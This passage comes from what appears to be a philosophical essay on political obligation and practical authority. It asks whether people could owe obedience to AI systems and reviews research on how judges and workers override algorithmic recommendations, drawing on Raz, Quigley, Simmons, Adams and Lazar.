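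0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 99% = 85.5% + 9.9% = 95.4%.

If she is overconfident, and is really right in only 80% of those cases, it is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 85.5% + 8.0% = 93.5%.

She breaks even when 85.5% plus a tenth of her accuracy in the confident cases equals 95%, which requires her to be right in 95% of those cases. She gains by overriding the adviser only if she is more accurate than he is in the cases where she overrides him.

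Her conduct hardly differs from that of someone who always follows him. Even when she feels confident, they usually agree. If her confidence is accurate, they disagree in only 590 of the 10,000 cases in which she feels confident, and she is right in 495 of those. An observer who watched a hundred of her decisions would more likely than not see her follow him every time. If she is overconfident, they disagree in 2,300 cases and he is right in 1,900 of them, so most of the time when she believes she is correcting one of his rare mistakes, she is the one who is wrong.

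Following directives by habit gives the same results as weighing them if something strikes her as wrong in exactly the cases where she would feel confident. She also doesn't have to form an opinion in the other 90,000 cases. If she breaks the habit in only half of the confident cases, both the gain and the loss are half as large.

| Policy | Her confidence is accurate | She is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
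| Always follow the adviser | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Follow by habit, noticing half of the confident cases | 95.2% | 94.25% |
| Weigh every time | 95.4% | 93.5% |

The example assumes that the adviser is as reliable when she is confident as when she isn't. This may be false if she is confident because she knows something he doesn't. Suppose he is right in only 60% of the cases where she is confident but in 98.9% of the rest, for 95% overall. If she overrode him in the confident cases and was right in only 80% of them, she would still score 97% overall. Overriding him raises her score only if she is more accurate than he is in those cases, and his overall record may be a poor guide to his accuracy there.

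### Raz's case for pre-emption

In a passage quoted in *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023), Raz rejects a compromise in which a person who knows that an authority judges better than she does treats its reasons as, say, 20 percent stronger than they seem to her. He argues that she makes mistakes only as often as the authority when the extra weight leads her to follow it, but as often as before when she still contradicts it, so she would do better to follow it every time.

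The worked example supports Raz in ordinary cases. If the woman picked 10,000 of these cases at random and followed her own judgement, she would be right in 7,000, whereas the adviser would have been right in 9,500. Giving his advice extra weight would help only to the extent that it stopped her from overriding him.

But Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information. Quigley objects that people who still disagree after giving a directive extra weight often do have such information, which is why they are more confident in those cases. Raz allows for part of this, since he exempts people such as the food chemist from authority on subjects they know well, and lets anyone disregard a directive that is clearly mistaken.

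Pre-emption also helps people coordinate, an advantage the example leaves out. If all drivers treat the traffic laws as settling what to do, each can safely assume that the others will comply. Quigley replies that coordination can't be enough for authority, since a tyrant can coordinate people by punishing them harshly. He adds that laws must be fairly simple for people to coordinate by them. A law with an exception for every possible circumstance would be impossible to use, so any usable law will be wrong in some cases, and everyone knows this.

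### Quigley's case for habit

A person with no expertise in a subject may still know something decisive about a single case. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. In his main example, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. Waivers are slow and hard to get. A woman lives beside a district boundary, and someone she loves is ill and suffering a few streets away on the other side, without proper care. She knows nothing about epidemics and thinks the policy is reasonable. But the officials had to draw the line somewhere, and she can hardly believe they knew better than she does whether she should cross it to help him. If the ban pre-empts her reasons for going, she has to stay home, a conclusion Quigley finds very hard to accept.

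Non-experts can also notice when an authority contradicts itself. Early in 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told most healthy people they didn't need masks, but wanted to save masks for medical staff, who would wear them whether or not they were infected. The academic Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical credentials, criticised this advice in the *New York Times* in March, and the agency changed its position in April. Quigley thinks someone with a weak immune system would have done better to reason for herself about masks, even though the agency knew far more about disease than she did. He doesn't think the agency's failure on masks was a good reason to distrust its later advice on vaccines.

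Raz's exception for clear mistakes doesn't cover enough of these cases, because many errors are detectable but not obvious. Quigley calls a directive suspicious if it is troubling enough to make someone want to think or find out more. An example is ordering a pilot to take part in a nuclear attack when the war is largely won. The pilot has good reason to defer to his superiors about military strategy, and they may say that the attack will save lives by ending the war sooner. He can't dismiss the order as he could an order to bomb a neutral city, but he surely ought to think about it.

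This creates a dilemma for Raz. To find out whether a suspicious order has authority over him, the pilot has to consider whether it is a good order, but if it does have authority, he may not act on his conclusion. Raz later wrote that people should examine an authority's legitimacy more thoroughly when the matter is important. Quigley replies that directives would then exclude no reasons in the cases people care about most, and pre-emption would apply only to trivial directives and those nobody thinks to question.

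He proposes that people follow the law by habit, by which he means an automatic disposition that people can train and that gives way in unusual circumstances. A commuter who drives the same way to work every day doesn't check for roadworks each morning, but she takes another road if she hears of any. Once something interrupts the habit, she may consider every reason she has.

Quigley illustrates the difference from pre-emption with an employee who may go home when the day's work is done but would annoy people by doing so often. To avoid thinking about it every day, he decides never to consider leaving early. While discussing this policy at lunch, he uses today as an example and realises it would be an ideal day to go, since he hasn't left early for months and has nothing useful to do. Quigley calls it bizarre that a pre-emptive policy would still require him to stay, even though he has already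 done the thinking it was meant to save him.

He seems right about policies meant to save effort, but some policies protect people from their own bad judgement. A gambler who has resolved never to enter a casino may also become convinced over lunch that tonight should be an exception, and her resolution helps her only if she distrusts such thoughts. Whether a directive should work like the employee's policy or the gambler's depends on why the person follows it.

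Quigley responds to the problem of bias by arguing that people should disobey only when they are considerably more confident than not. Someone who has thought a case through and is 51% sure that the authority is wrong should still comply, and she might insist on being at least 75% sure. A 75% threshold would change nothing in the worked example. The woman believes that she is 99% reliable in her confident cases and that the adviser is 95% reliable. When they disagree, she will therefore put the chance that she is right at 495 out of 590, or about 84%, and override him. If she is overconfident, the true chance is 400 out of 2,300, or about 17%, but she makes the same calculation. A 90% threshold would stop her from overriding him at all, but it would also stop someone whose confidence was accurate. Quigley's thresholds exclude judgements that a person already knows to be shaky, but not those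 about which she is overconfident.

He adds that if people are too biased to correct for this, they are also too biased to judge which subjects they know well, so Raz's view would face the same problem. This is only partly convincing. A food chemist can assess her expertise calmly by looking at her training and record, whereas people tend to doubt a speed limit when they are late. But people can also keep a record of their overrides. In the example, a dozen checked results would usually distinguish someone who is right in 84% of her overrides from someone who is right in 17%. This works only where people can find out whether they were right, and a driver who speeds home and arrives safely has learned very little about how dangerous it was.

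Quigley thinks his view is compatible with philosophical anarchism but doesn't require it. His view would make Simmons's advice easier to follow. Weighing all the reasons at every red light would exhaust an anarchist and probably make her a worse driver. She could instead weigh the reasons for having a habit of following traffic laws, then rely on the habit until something interrupts it. The habit would give her a small reason to comply even with a poorly justified law, because each violation weakens a habit worth keeping. Quigley warns that habits of obedience can also become so strong that people stop noticing when a law is bad. A harmful directive that looks like all the others also won't prompt anyone to stop and weigh the reasons.

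### Why rulers may demand what subjects needn't give

Rulers may have good reason to demand obedience in cases where their subjects have no good reason to obey. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has called this the asymmetry of authority.

Suppose an official must set one rule for everyone who uses the adviser. Half of them are right in 99% of the cases where they feel confident, and the other half in 80%. If the official allows overrides, people will get 94.45% of their decisions right on average, so the official does better to forbid them. The official should allow them only if at least 79% of people are in the accurate group. Yet a person in that group still gets better results by overriding the adviser. That person and the official could agree on all these figures, and neither would be making a mistake. The official may even have good reason to punish a successful override, because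 anyone who breaks the rule can claim to have been sure.

A government may therefore be sincere and reasonable in insisting that citizens always obey, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to. Still, a citizen's feeling sure isn't evidence that she belongs to the accurate half, because everyone in the overconfident half also believes they belong to it. Before relying on her own judgment, she needs other evidence, such as a good record or a fact about her situation that the lawmakers couldn't have known.

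### Differences that remain when people act alike

Whether someone has a duty to obey can matter even if it makes no difference to what she does. Suppose a town orders householders to clear the snow from the pavement by eight o'clock. One householder does so every snowy morning for years, until one day she oversleeps. Nobody watching her over those years could have told whether she was obeying the town or being considerate to pedestrians.

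Suppose a town orders residents to clear the snow outside their homes, and one resident doesn't. If a pedestrian slips on the ice there and breaks his wrist, the anarchist and the defender of political obligation can agree that she has wronged him. They disagree if nobody walks past before the snow melts. The anarchist will say that she has wronged nobody, while the defender will say that she has still failed the town, or perhaps the neighbours who cleared their own snow.

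The two views also differ about who may tell her to clear the pavement. On either view, a neighbour in a wheelchair who can't get past has a good claim to her help. If the town has a right to her obedience, a town inspector can demand that she clear the pavement simply because the town has ordered it. Otherwise he can point out the danger and mention the fine, but he has no more standing to insist than any other passer-by.

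Afterwards, she may owe the pedestrian an apology and some help with his medical bills, whether or not she had a duty to obey the town. If she had that duty, she also owes the town an explanation and should regard the fine as a debt. If she didn't, the fine is just a cost the town has imposed on her. She may have good reasons to pay it, such as avoiding a larger one, but she wouldn't be cheating anybody if she found a way out of it.

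The burden of justification also shifts. If she had a duty to obey, she would need a good enough excuse for not clearing the snow, and oversleeping may not be one. Without that duty, the town has to justify fining her for a lapse that affected nobody.

These differences can affect later conduct, since a person who thinks she owes an apology is more likely to make one. They also give the anarchist a partial answer to Gans's charge that her view is toothless, because the view changes what the town can blame her for, even though it may rarely affect her shoveling.

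### Authority without a duty to obey

Viehoff (2025), in the draft paper *Authority and Control*, rejects the assumption made so far that practical authority involves a duty to obey. He thinks of authority as a tool that gives one person control over another's actions by mere say-so. She has this control if what he does depends reliably on what she tells him to do, even when he would rather do something else. Control of this kind takes less effort and is more precise than other kinds. A head chef who decides that the fish would be better poached than fried only has to say so, whereas if she relied on threats or bribes, she would have to check what the sous-chef did and then punish or pay him.

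Directives control people's conduct only if the conduct depends on them, but people needn't have the directives in mind. Viehoff points out that people in a large organisation may keep within the law without thinking about it, because they show their plans to a lawyer who would stop anything illegal. The law still controls what they do. He concludes that an authoritative directive gives someone a reason to do what it says, and that a duty to obey it would be a further demand, which the law doesn't usually make.

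He also doesn't think the reason has to be a moral duty. A footballer in a friendly league can play as an individualist or as a cog in the machine. If he chooses to be a cog, the coach's instructions settle where he ought to be on the pitch, even when he rightly thinks he could do more good elsewhere. He may also change his mind and become an individualist without wronging anyone.

For Viehoff, one person normally has authority over another when it is valuable for her to control his actions and he has an undefeated reason to help realise that value. If he has an equally good reason to do something else, as the footballer does, her authority lasts only while he chooses to go along with it. This leaves room for Schauer's asymmetry, because control may be very valuable to a ruler even when a subject has better reasons not to give it to her.

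The worked example counted only how many decisions were right, but Viehoff points out that it can also be valuable for other people to be able to rely on someone to do as directed. A sous-chef who changes a dish whenever he feels sure may improve that dish but spoil the menu. In the example, when the woman's confidence is accurate, her overrides change 590 decisions and produce 400 more right ones. But if each override disrupted other people's plans and so did more than about two-thirds as much harm as a wrong decision, she would still do better to follow the adviser every time. Viehoff uses this point to defend Raz against critics who say that a reason to develop a disposition to follow directives isn't a reason to follow a mistaken one. If the chef's reliable control is valuable, the sous-chef has some reason to do as she says every time, even when he thinks she is wrong.

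The account gives odd results where the control depends on violence. The dictator will kill innocent people if his ministers don't do what his son says, so the boy determines what they ought to do just by saying it. Viehoff accepts that the boy therefore has authority over them, and calls this authority illegitimate because it rests on the father's wrongful threat. But Viehoff also distinguishes authority from control by threats, and it is hard to see why the boy has authority if a gunman doesn't. Viehoff could answer that the boy threatens nobody and only has to speak. By that reasoning, a gunman's messenger who decided which valuables the victims must hand over would also have authority.

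Simmons could accept much of this account and still deny that states have a right to their citizens' obedience. The footballer's coach has no such right. If the town has only the coach's kind of authority, the householder who overslept may have failed to do what she ought, but she hasn't wronged the town. The anarchist does, however, have to give up the inference that a directive can settle what she should do only if she has a duty to obey it. A driver with no such duty may still have decisive reason to let the traffic laws determine which side of the road she uses.

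Viehoff doesn't think the law's authority can be optional the way the coach's is, because the law couldn't settle disputes peacefully if people were free to opt out. He suggests that everyone's interest in a peaceful settlement may be strong enough to support a rule against opting out. That interest would give people reason to accept a court's decision about a disputed boundary, but it would be much harder to show that it gives them reason to let the state control whether they smoke marijuana at home.

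## Could anyone have a duty to obey an AI system?

Most people think drivers ought to stop at a red traffic light, but nobody thinks drivers owe anything to the light. If they have a duty to obey, they owe it to the state that put the light there or to the other people on the road. Many AI directives work in the same way, so it is easy to find cases where someone ought to follow an AI system's directive, but much harder to find one where the system itself has a right to obedience.

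Simmons tests states by asking what each theory of political obligation requires and whether the facts meet those requirements. He wrote about states, so applying his method to AI systems goes beyond his own claims.

### Directives that come from someone else

Suppose a program tells a warehouse worker through her headset which shelf to go to next. She probably has a duty to go, because she agreed to do the work her employer gives her. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams traces an employer's authority to this agreement, not to a separate duty to be as productive as possible.

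Adams also holds that officials exercise authority delegated by their institution. A clerk needn't be trustworthy herself for her orders to bind people, as long as the institution as a whole is. If she stamps an order by accident, the institution's rules settle whether it counts. An employer can use software in much the same way. If a hospital's rota program mistakenly schedules a nurse for Sunday, and the hospital's rule is that the rota stands until a manager changes it, she should turn up or ring the manager. She owes this to the hospital, and perhaps to the colleagues who would have to cover for her.

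One way to tell whom a person owes a duty is to ask who can release her from it. If the warehouse manager says to ignore the headset today, the worker no longer has a duty to follow its instructions today. The program can release her only if her employer has given it that job. If a faulty update makes the program tell workers to skip their breaks, against the employer's policy, they have no duty to skip them.

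A state can also issue directives through software. If a program calculates a citizen's tax bill, she has whatever duty to pay she would have if an official had calculated it. On Simmons's view, she usually has no duty to obey in either case. Using software can't give a state authority it lacks, and it might weaken the authority it has. On Adams's account, an agency that lets an unreliable program decide who gets benefits may no longer be trustworthy enough to demand that people defer to its decisions.

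Promises between individuals work similarly. Suppose a man with diabetes promises his wife that he will take whatever dose of insulin his app recommends. If he skips a dose because he feels fine, he breaks his promise to her. She can release him from it, but the app's developer can't. The app only determines what the promise requires him to do, as a coin toss might determine which of two friends buys dinner.

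Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, similarly thinks that social relations between people and bots are so far reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy the bots, though he adds that generative AI may change this. Himma holds that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative commands, which would rule out commands from a machine. Even if he is right, a legislature could require people to act on a program's output, as it already does with traffic lights.

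### Have users agreed to obey?

Consent should be easier to establish for AI systems than for states, because most people can delete an app, while many can't realistically leave their country. But a woman who accepts a navigation app's terms of service hasn't promised to follow the app's directions. She may have promised the company not to copy its maps or resell its data, and she breaks none of the terms if she drives straight on when the app directs her to turn left. If she didn't read the terms, it's doubtful that she consented to anything, but reading them carefully wouldn't give her a duty to turn left either.

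Consent could create a duty of obedience only if the terms contained a promise to follow the app's instructions, and she understood and freely accepted that promise. A company could write such terms. But if a fitness firm offered refunds only to customers who followed its program's plan every day, following the plan would normally just be a condition of the refund. A customer who skipped a day would lose the refund but wouldn't wrong anyone.

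If she did promise to obey, she would owe her obedience to the company. She would owe it to the program only if she had made the promise to the program, and a promise gives whoever receives it a claim that they can insist on or waive. A program can display the words "you are released from your promise", but it is doubtful that she would wrong the program by breaking her promise without that release. This might change if there were ever an AI system with interests of its own.

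### Fair play, natural duty and membership

A duty of fair play arises only when other people make sacrifices for a shared scheme. Suppose the navigation app reduces traffic jams by having drivers take turns on a slower route. A driver who enjoys the clear roads but ignores the app whenever her turn comes exploits the others. She chose to install the app, so Simmons couldn't say that she merely received these benefits, as he says of national defence. She may therefore have a duty to take the slow road, but she would owe it to the other drivers, and it would lapse if most of them ignored the app. It also wouldn't require her to follow the app's suggestions about where to eat.

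The app itself makes no sacrifice for her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) assume in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that present AI systems have no welfare, so they find it unclear whether anyone could benefit such systems in return. This is also a problem for an argument from gratitude. They also cite a warning that a robot carrying out a command can seem to be returning a favour, which may prompt its user to do something for it.

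Natural duties provide a stronger reason to follow some AI directives. Suppose a man's heart stops in a railway station, and an emergency app tells a passer-by to fetch the defibrillator while another volunteer begins chest compressions. She should do as it says, because he may die if she doesn't and the other volunteer is counting on her. But if an equally good rival app had alerted them both instead, she would have had the same reason to follow that one. Like the natural duty of justice, her duty to help doesn't bind her to any particular source of directives. She has reason to follow this app rather than its rival only because the other volunteer is using it.

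A theory of membership would have to show that simply being an AI system's user, pupil or companion brings a duty to obey it. Earp and colleagues describe an AI teacher that explains well, notices when students are confused and sets assignments that help them learn. They think its students might come to feel obliged to follow its instructions, and not only because a human put it in charge. Students could plausibly feel this way, but Simmons's reply to people who feel bound by the state applies here too, since students can feel an obligation they don't have. Pupils may well have duties as pupils, such as not disrupting the lesson, but they owe these to their classmates and the school.

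### Does expertise give a machine authority?

Raz's theory offers the best case for a machine's authority. A sufficiently reliable AI system might satisfy his normal justification thesis, since following its directives could help people act better on the reasons they already have. Adams notes that critics have worried that the theory would make us subject to reliable computers, along with personal trainers and financial advisers.

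*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) sets out Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz about financial advisers. Darwall supposes that he would provide better for his retirement by following an expert's directives, and that he has no good reason not to. This seems to satisfy Raz's test. Yet although the expert is in a position to say what he should do, she can't order him to do it and has no right to his obedience. The same seems true of an AI system that chooses pension funds, however good its choices are.

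Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but he denies that his thesis gives her any. Once she has named a fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so he would do no better by following her directive than by acting on his own belief. He will have to ask her again about his next investment, but once she answers, he will know as well as she does what to choose there too.

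According to McBride, Raz's reply also requires that a person be able to know that the authority knows better than she does. An excellent medical AI system would therefore have no authority over a patient who could not find out how reliable it was.

Raz makes an exception to his reply for expert directives that coordinate people or fix a vague boundary, because these directives help determine what people should do. Suppose a program directs cars away from a wildfire by assigning each to one of four roads. The north road is the right one for one driver partly because the program has sent other cars elsewhere. On Raz's view, the program might well have authority over her.

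Raz's reply may also take away too much authority from human experts. When a regulator bans a food additive because it causes cancer, a citizen who believes the regulator learns that she should avoid the additive. By Raz's reasoning, the regulator would have given her knowledge but exercised no authority. Star and Delmas (2011) defend Raz against Darwall in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, but they acknowledge a similar difficulty. If Raz requires the two sides to know too little, it seems implausible that there is any practical authority, and if he requires them to know too much, only expertise is left.

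Himma's objection applies even to the wildfire program. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, Himma (2007) argues, much as Crowe does, that the source of a traffic law matters only because other people follow it, so a driver who breaks the law does wrong by endangering them. Likewise, a driver who takes the south road against the program's instructions may block an ambulance or trap the cars behind her. She wrongs those people, but she does no further wrong by disobeying the program.

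Himma also imagines an infallible moral adviser who always tells people to do exactly what morality requires. People would have a duty to do everything this adviser said, but only because each act was already their duty. If infallibility doesn't create a right to be obeyed, no improvement in an AI system's accuracy will create one either.

A defender of Raz could object that many people wouldn't understand the adviser's reasons. These people could explain their actions only by saying that the adviser had told them to, which sounds like obedience. But people also leave a building because the smoke alarm has gone off, often without seeing any smoke. The alarm is evidence of a fire, and they have no duty to obey it. An infallible adviser's directives would be much better evidence of what people ought to do, but they would still be only evidence.

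Himma accepts that someone who knows very little about a subject may be wise to let an expert's instructions replace her own judgement. He doubts that this is normal for reasonably competent people, who can often benefit from an expert's advice by giving it great weight. Even when a patient has good reason to follow a doctor's instructions, he denies that the doctor has a right to rule the patient.

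Star and Delmas are willing to go further and grant authority to an alarm clock. Their example comes from Darwall, who imagines a clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. Darwall thinks the owner may do well to treat the recording as an order, but that the clock has no standing to hold him to account if he goes back to sleep. Star and Delmas reply that a life coach hired by the owner would have authority to get him up at seven, and they see no reason why a clock couldn't have the same authority.

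This doesn't directly answer the question about AI, because they are using a weaker idea of authority. They say the owner would be imprudent to ignore the coach, but don't claim that anyone could blame him for it. They also count a stranger's warning that the ice is giving way as authoritative, even if the person on the ice has no obligation to the stranger. An anarchist can accept that machines have authority in this sense, because it doesn't include a right to obedience.

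They do draw a useful contrast between the hired coach and a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and now tells you to change your life. The stranger may be right, but you have no good grounds for trusting him. An AI system that has gathered a lot of data about someone may be in the stranger's position until she has evidence of how well it performs.

### Could a machine accept responsibility?

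Adams accepts much of Raz's theory but thinks it makes authority too easy to acquire. On the view Adams proposes, one person has authority over another only if four conditions hold:

- the subject already has a duty weighty enough to limit her right to decide for herself
- she is more likely to fulfil it by following the other person's commands than by using her own judgement
- the other person understands and accepts the responsibility that comes with giving commands
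- the other person is trustworthy enough, given how much the subject stands to lose by deferring.

The condition about duty rules out personal trainers, and it would probably rule out most chatbots, because people usually ask them about matters they have a right to decide for themselves.

Emergencies are different. Adams imagines you hiking with a friend who is a doctor. Far from any phone signal, you find several hikers unconscious and badly hurt. You have a duty to help, your friend knows how, and she is trustworthy and takes responsibility for what she tells you to do. Adams concludes that you must do as she says, whatever you think of her instructions.

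Now suppose your friend is a plumber, but your phone has a medical program that works offline. You still have the duty, and the program knows more than either of you, but there seems to be no one who accepts responsibility. Adams argues that a person who commands others leads them to do things they might not have chosen to do, and so has to answer for the results. Someone who doesn't appreciate this has no authority, even if people ought to do what she says for other reasons. The program can display the sentence "I take full responsibility", but it won't have to answer to anyone if a hiker dies. You should still follow its instructions, because the hikers need help and you have no better guidance.

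The doctor has the standing to demand that you do as she says, which the program seems to lack. The difference isn't that you owe your obedience to her, since Adams denies that people must owe their deference to the authority itself.

Adams's treatment of institutions suggests an objection. A government has no mind with which to grasp the gravity of its commands, but Adams thinks it can accept responsibility through a constitution, published reasons and ways of holding it to account. Perhaps an AI system could do so through a public record of its decisions, an appeals procedure and a fund to compensate people it harms. But if a company set up these arrangements, the company would be accepting responsibility, and the program would be in the position of the clerk. The case is harder if the system runs them itself, with no person or institution behind it, and changes its conduct in response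 to complaints. If such a system were also trustworthy, it might meet Adams's conditions, though its authority would still extend only to duties that people already had.

Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could have authority over a person. They say that if authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, and AI systems lack that capacity, then a system can only act as if it had authority. They compare such a system to a child who orders her older siblings about. The siblings may play along, but her orders don't put them under any obligation.

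They do expect that people may come to defer to systems that keep performing well, which would give those systems an informal authority. They also warn that providers may keep more control over a system than they admit, while its human operators take most of the blame when it fails. This is a practical reason to ask who is behind an AI system's directives. A warehouse worker who thinks of the program as her boss may never complain to the manager who set its targets.

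### Power without directives

An anarchist has much less to object to in most AI systems than in a state. A state claims a right to obedience and punishes people who disobey, and its residents can't easily leave. When a chatbot tells someone to see a doctor, neither the chatbot nor its maker normally claims that she has a duty to obey. The chatbot can't punish her for ignoring the advice, and she can stop using it whenever she likes.

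These differences shrink when an institution uses the system to direct people. The warehouse worker can't take off her headset without risking her job, and someone applying for benefits may have nowhere else to go. In such cases the institution, not the system, claims authority and applies the pressure, so the institution's right to do so needs defending.

Lazar points out that software can also control people without telling them to do anything, by shaping their options in advance so that they comply. He calls this pre-emptive governance, a term unrelated to Raz's pre-emptive reasons. One of his examples is the personal space boundary in Meta's virtual world, Horizon.

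Lazar takes the idea to its limit in a thought experiment called Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their lives. The software makes it impossible to assault anyone, steal virtual property or send a message the designers have forbidden. Nobody has a duty to obey, because nobody can disobey. The inhabitants can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar infers that the right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist or interfere and not, as Simmons held, to a duty to obey.

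Lazar thinks a private company's claim to this right would be very doubtful. People who settle questions of right and wrong for others without their authorisation fail to treat them as equals and leave them no say in the rules they share. Democratic authorisation would help answer both complaints. He also thinks the question of authority would remain even if the designers had all died and only their algorithms governed.

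Pre-Emptopolis seems to show that someone can govern without needing anyone's obedience. But Pre-Emptopolis issues no directives, so it doesn't show that a government that rules by issuing them could have a right to rule without its subjects having a duty to obey. Simmons could also ask why the inhabitants would have a duty not to resist. This duty needs a justification as much as a duty to obey does, and the justification would have to come from the same theories. Lazar's appeal to democratic authorisation is unlikely to satisfy Simmons, who doesn't think voting binds people to obey.

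Real platforms are less perfect than Pre-Emptopolis, so their users can sometimes resist. Suppose a social network's filter blocks the word "breast", and a woman in a cancer support group misspells it to get past the filter. If she freely promised the company not to evade its filters, she may have wronged it slightly. If she joined only because it was the one place where patients could find each other, her agreement is about as weak as the tacit consent of someone who has never left the country where she was born. In that case, Simmons's approach would let her misspell the word, since doing so harms nobody. Lazar could agree, because he distinguishes resisting a governing power from resisting one of its rules, and he says that a right to govern doesn't rule out the second.

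## Do people who regard AI output as advice still judge it for themselves?

Someone can be certain that she has no duty to obey an AI system and still follow all its directives. The anarchist's stance makes a practical difference only if people who feel free to reject an AI system's output keep judging it for themselves and tend to reject it when it is wrong.

Researchers usually look for independent judgment by counting overrides, cases in which someone acts against a recommendation. Much of the best evidence concerns American judges who set bail. In many courts, a scoring system estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again before trial. It then recommends release or something stricter, but the judge may disregard the recommendation.

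### How often people override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain someone but only 12% of those to release. Some of the overridden recommendations to release may reflect the defendant's lack of money more than the judge's opinion, because the study counts people who didn't pay their bail as detained.

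*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the AI recommendation in about half of the 1,891 hearings analysed. In those hearings, the judge overrode about 48% of the recommendations to demand cash bail and 11% of those to release the defendant without a deposit.

In the other half of the hearings, the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, and the decision still matched it 69.9% of the time. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. Judges and scoring systems look at much of the same criminal record, so they often reach the same answer separately. Someone who knew only the 75.5% figure would greatly overestimate how much the recommendations influenced the judge.

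*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to address this problem. Where possible, researchers record a person's answer before she sees the AI's, and count only the cases in which the two disagree. Otherwise, they compare people who received advice with people who didn't. A rough version of the second method suggests that showing the recommendation in Dane County removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements.

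Agreement can also occur when a judge uses a risk score to defend a decision she would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive measures. A court record would show such a judge complying with the recommendation, even if the recommendation had not influenced her.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A study of sentencing found that the recommendations lost influence over time. But most of this research comes from the United States, and most of the tools are simple statistical scores that add up points for factors like age and past arrests.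 A judge who readily disregards such a score might respond differently to a chatbot that can discuss the case with her.

Less is known about workplaces where software directs people from one task to the next. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a system that gives each worker a sequence of tasks. Sinchaisri reports that experienced workers override the system more often than new workers do, and that their deviations are sometimes good, which leaves open how often they aren't.

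### Whether overrides improve the results

Someone can override a program often without judging its recommendations well. Suppose a clerk disagrees with a program in a hundred cases, and the program is right in eighty of them. If she accepts half of its correct recommendations and half of its mistaken ones, she overrides it fifty times, but she would do as well on average by tossing a coin. Her judgement adds something only if she is more likely to accept a recommendation when it is right than when it is wrong.

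Most of the judges Angelova and her colleagues studied did badly by this standard. A judge may override the program just to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the 80% the program rated safest had been released instead. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from differences between judges who received cases more or less at random.

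The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the program at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the program at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the program lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A few judges have relevant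 knowledge that the program lacks, and a rule against all overrides would waste it. But how readily a judge overrides the program is a very poor guide to whether she has such knowledge.

The Dane County trial is more favourable to human judgement. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it every time would have made them worse, because the judge would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model that the researchers tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse.

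These two studies don't necessarily conflict. They examined different scoring systems, and the first held each judge's release rate fixed, while the second treated the system's severity as a fault. The first also relies on estimates of what detained defendants would have done, whereas the second compares hearings in which the judge was randomly either shown the score or not. Together they suggest that whether people should override a system depends heavily on the system and the person, as it did for the woman and her adviser in the earlier numerical example.

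Research in medicine and hiring is similarly mixed. Angelova and her colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

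Another difficulty is that medical experiments must include enough bad advice to test whether people accept it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) simulated an AI system that gave twelve recommendations on blood transfusions and neurosurgery for emergency patients, three of them deliberately wrong. A system in a hospital would presumably err less often. Doctors who seldom see mistakes may get worse at spotting them, so the experiment's error rate could make people look more vigilant than they would be at work.

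The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising. Combinations also did better when people alone outperformed the AI system.

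This finding doesn't mean that people stopped judging, since they would have matched the better AI systems if they had always followed them. More likely, they often accepted or rejected advice in the wrong cases. They may still have done better with the advice than without it, because someone can improve with an AI system's help and still do worse than the system alone.

Researchers have since tried other ways of combining human and AI judgment. *Beyond AI advice* reports that accuracy improves when people and AI systems answer independently and someone combines their answers afterwards. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts only where the AI system's confidence was 0.75 or lower, since the system made more mistakes when it was less confident. Neither method relies on people to notice, during a task, which recommendations to reject.

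### Whether calling it advice makes a difference

A program can report that a defendant has a moderate risk of missing court, or it can also recommend releasing him. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky's change from reporting risk to recommending a decision. Judges there already had access to defendants' risk levels. In June 2011 a new policy began recommending that they not demand money bail from anyone whose risk was low or moderate.

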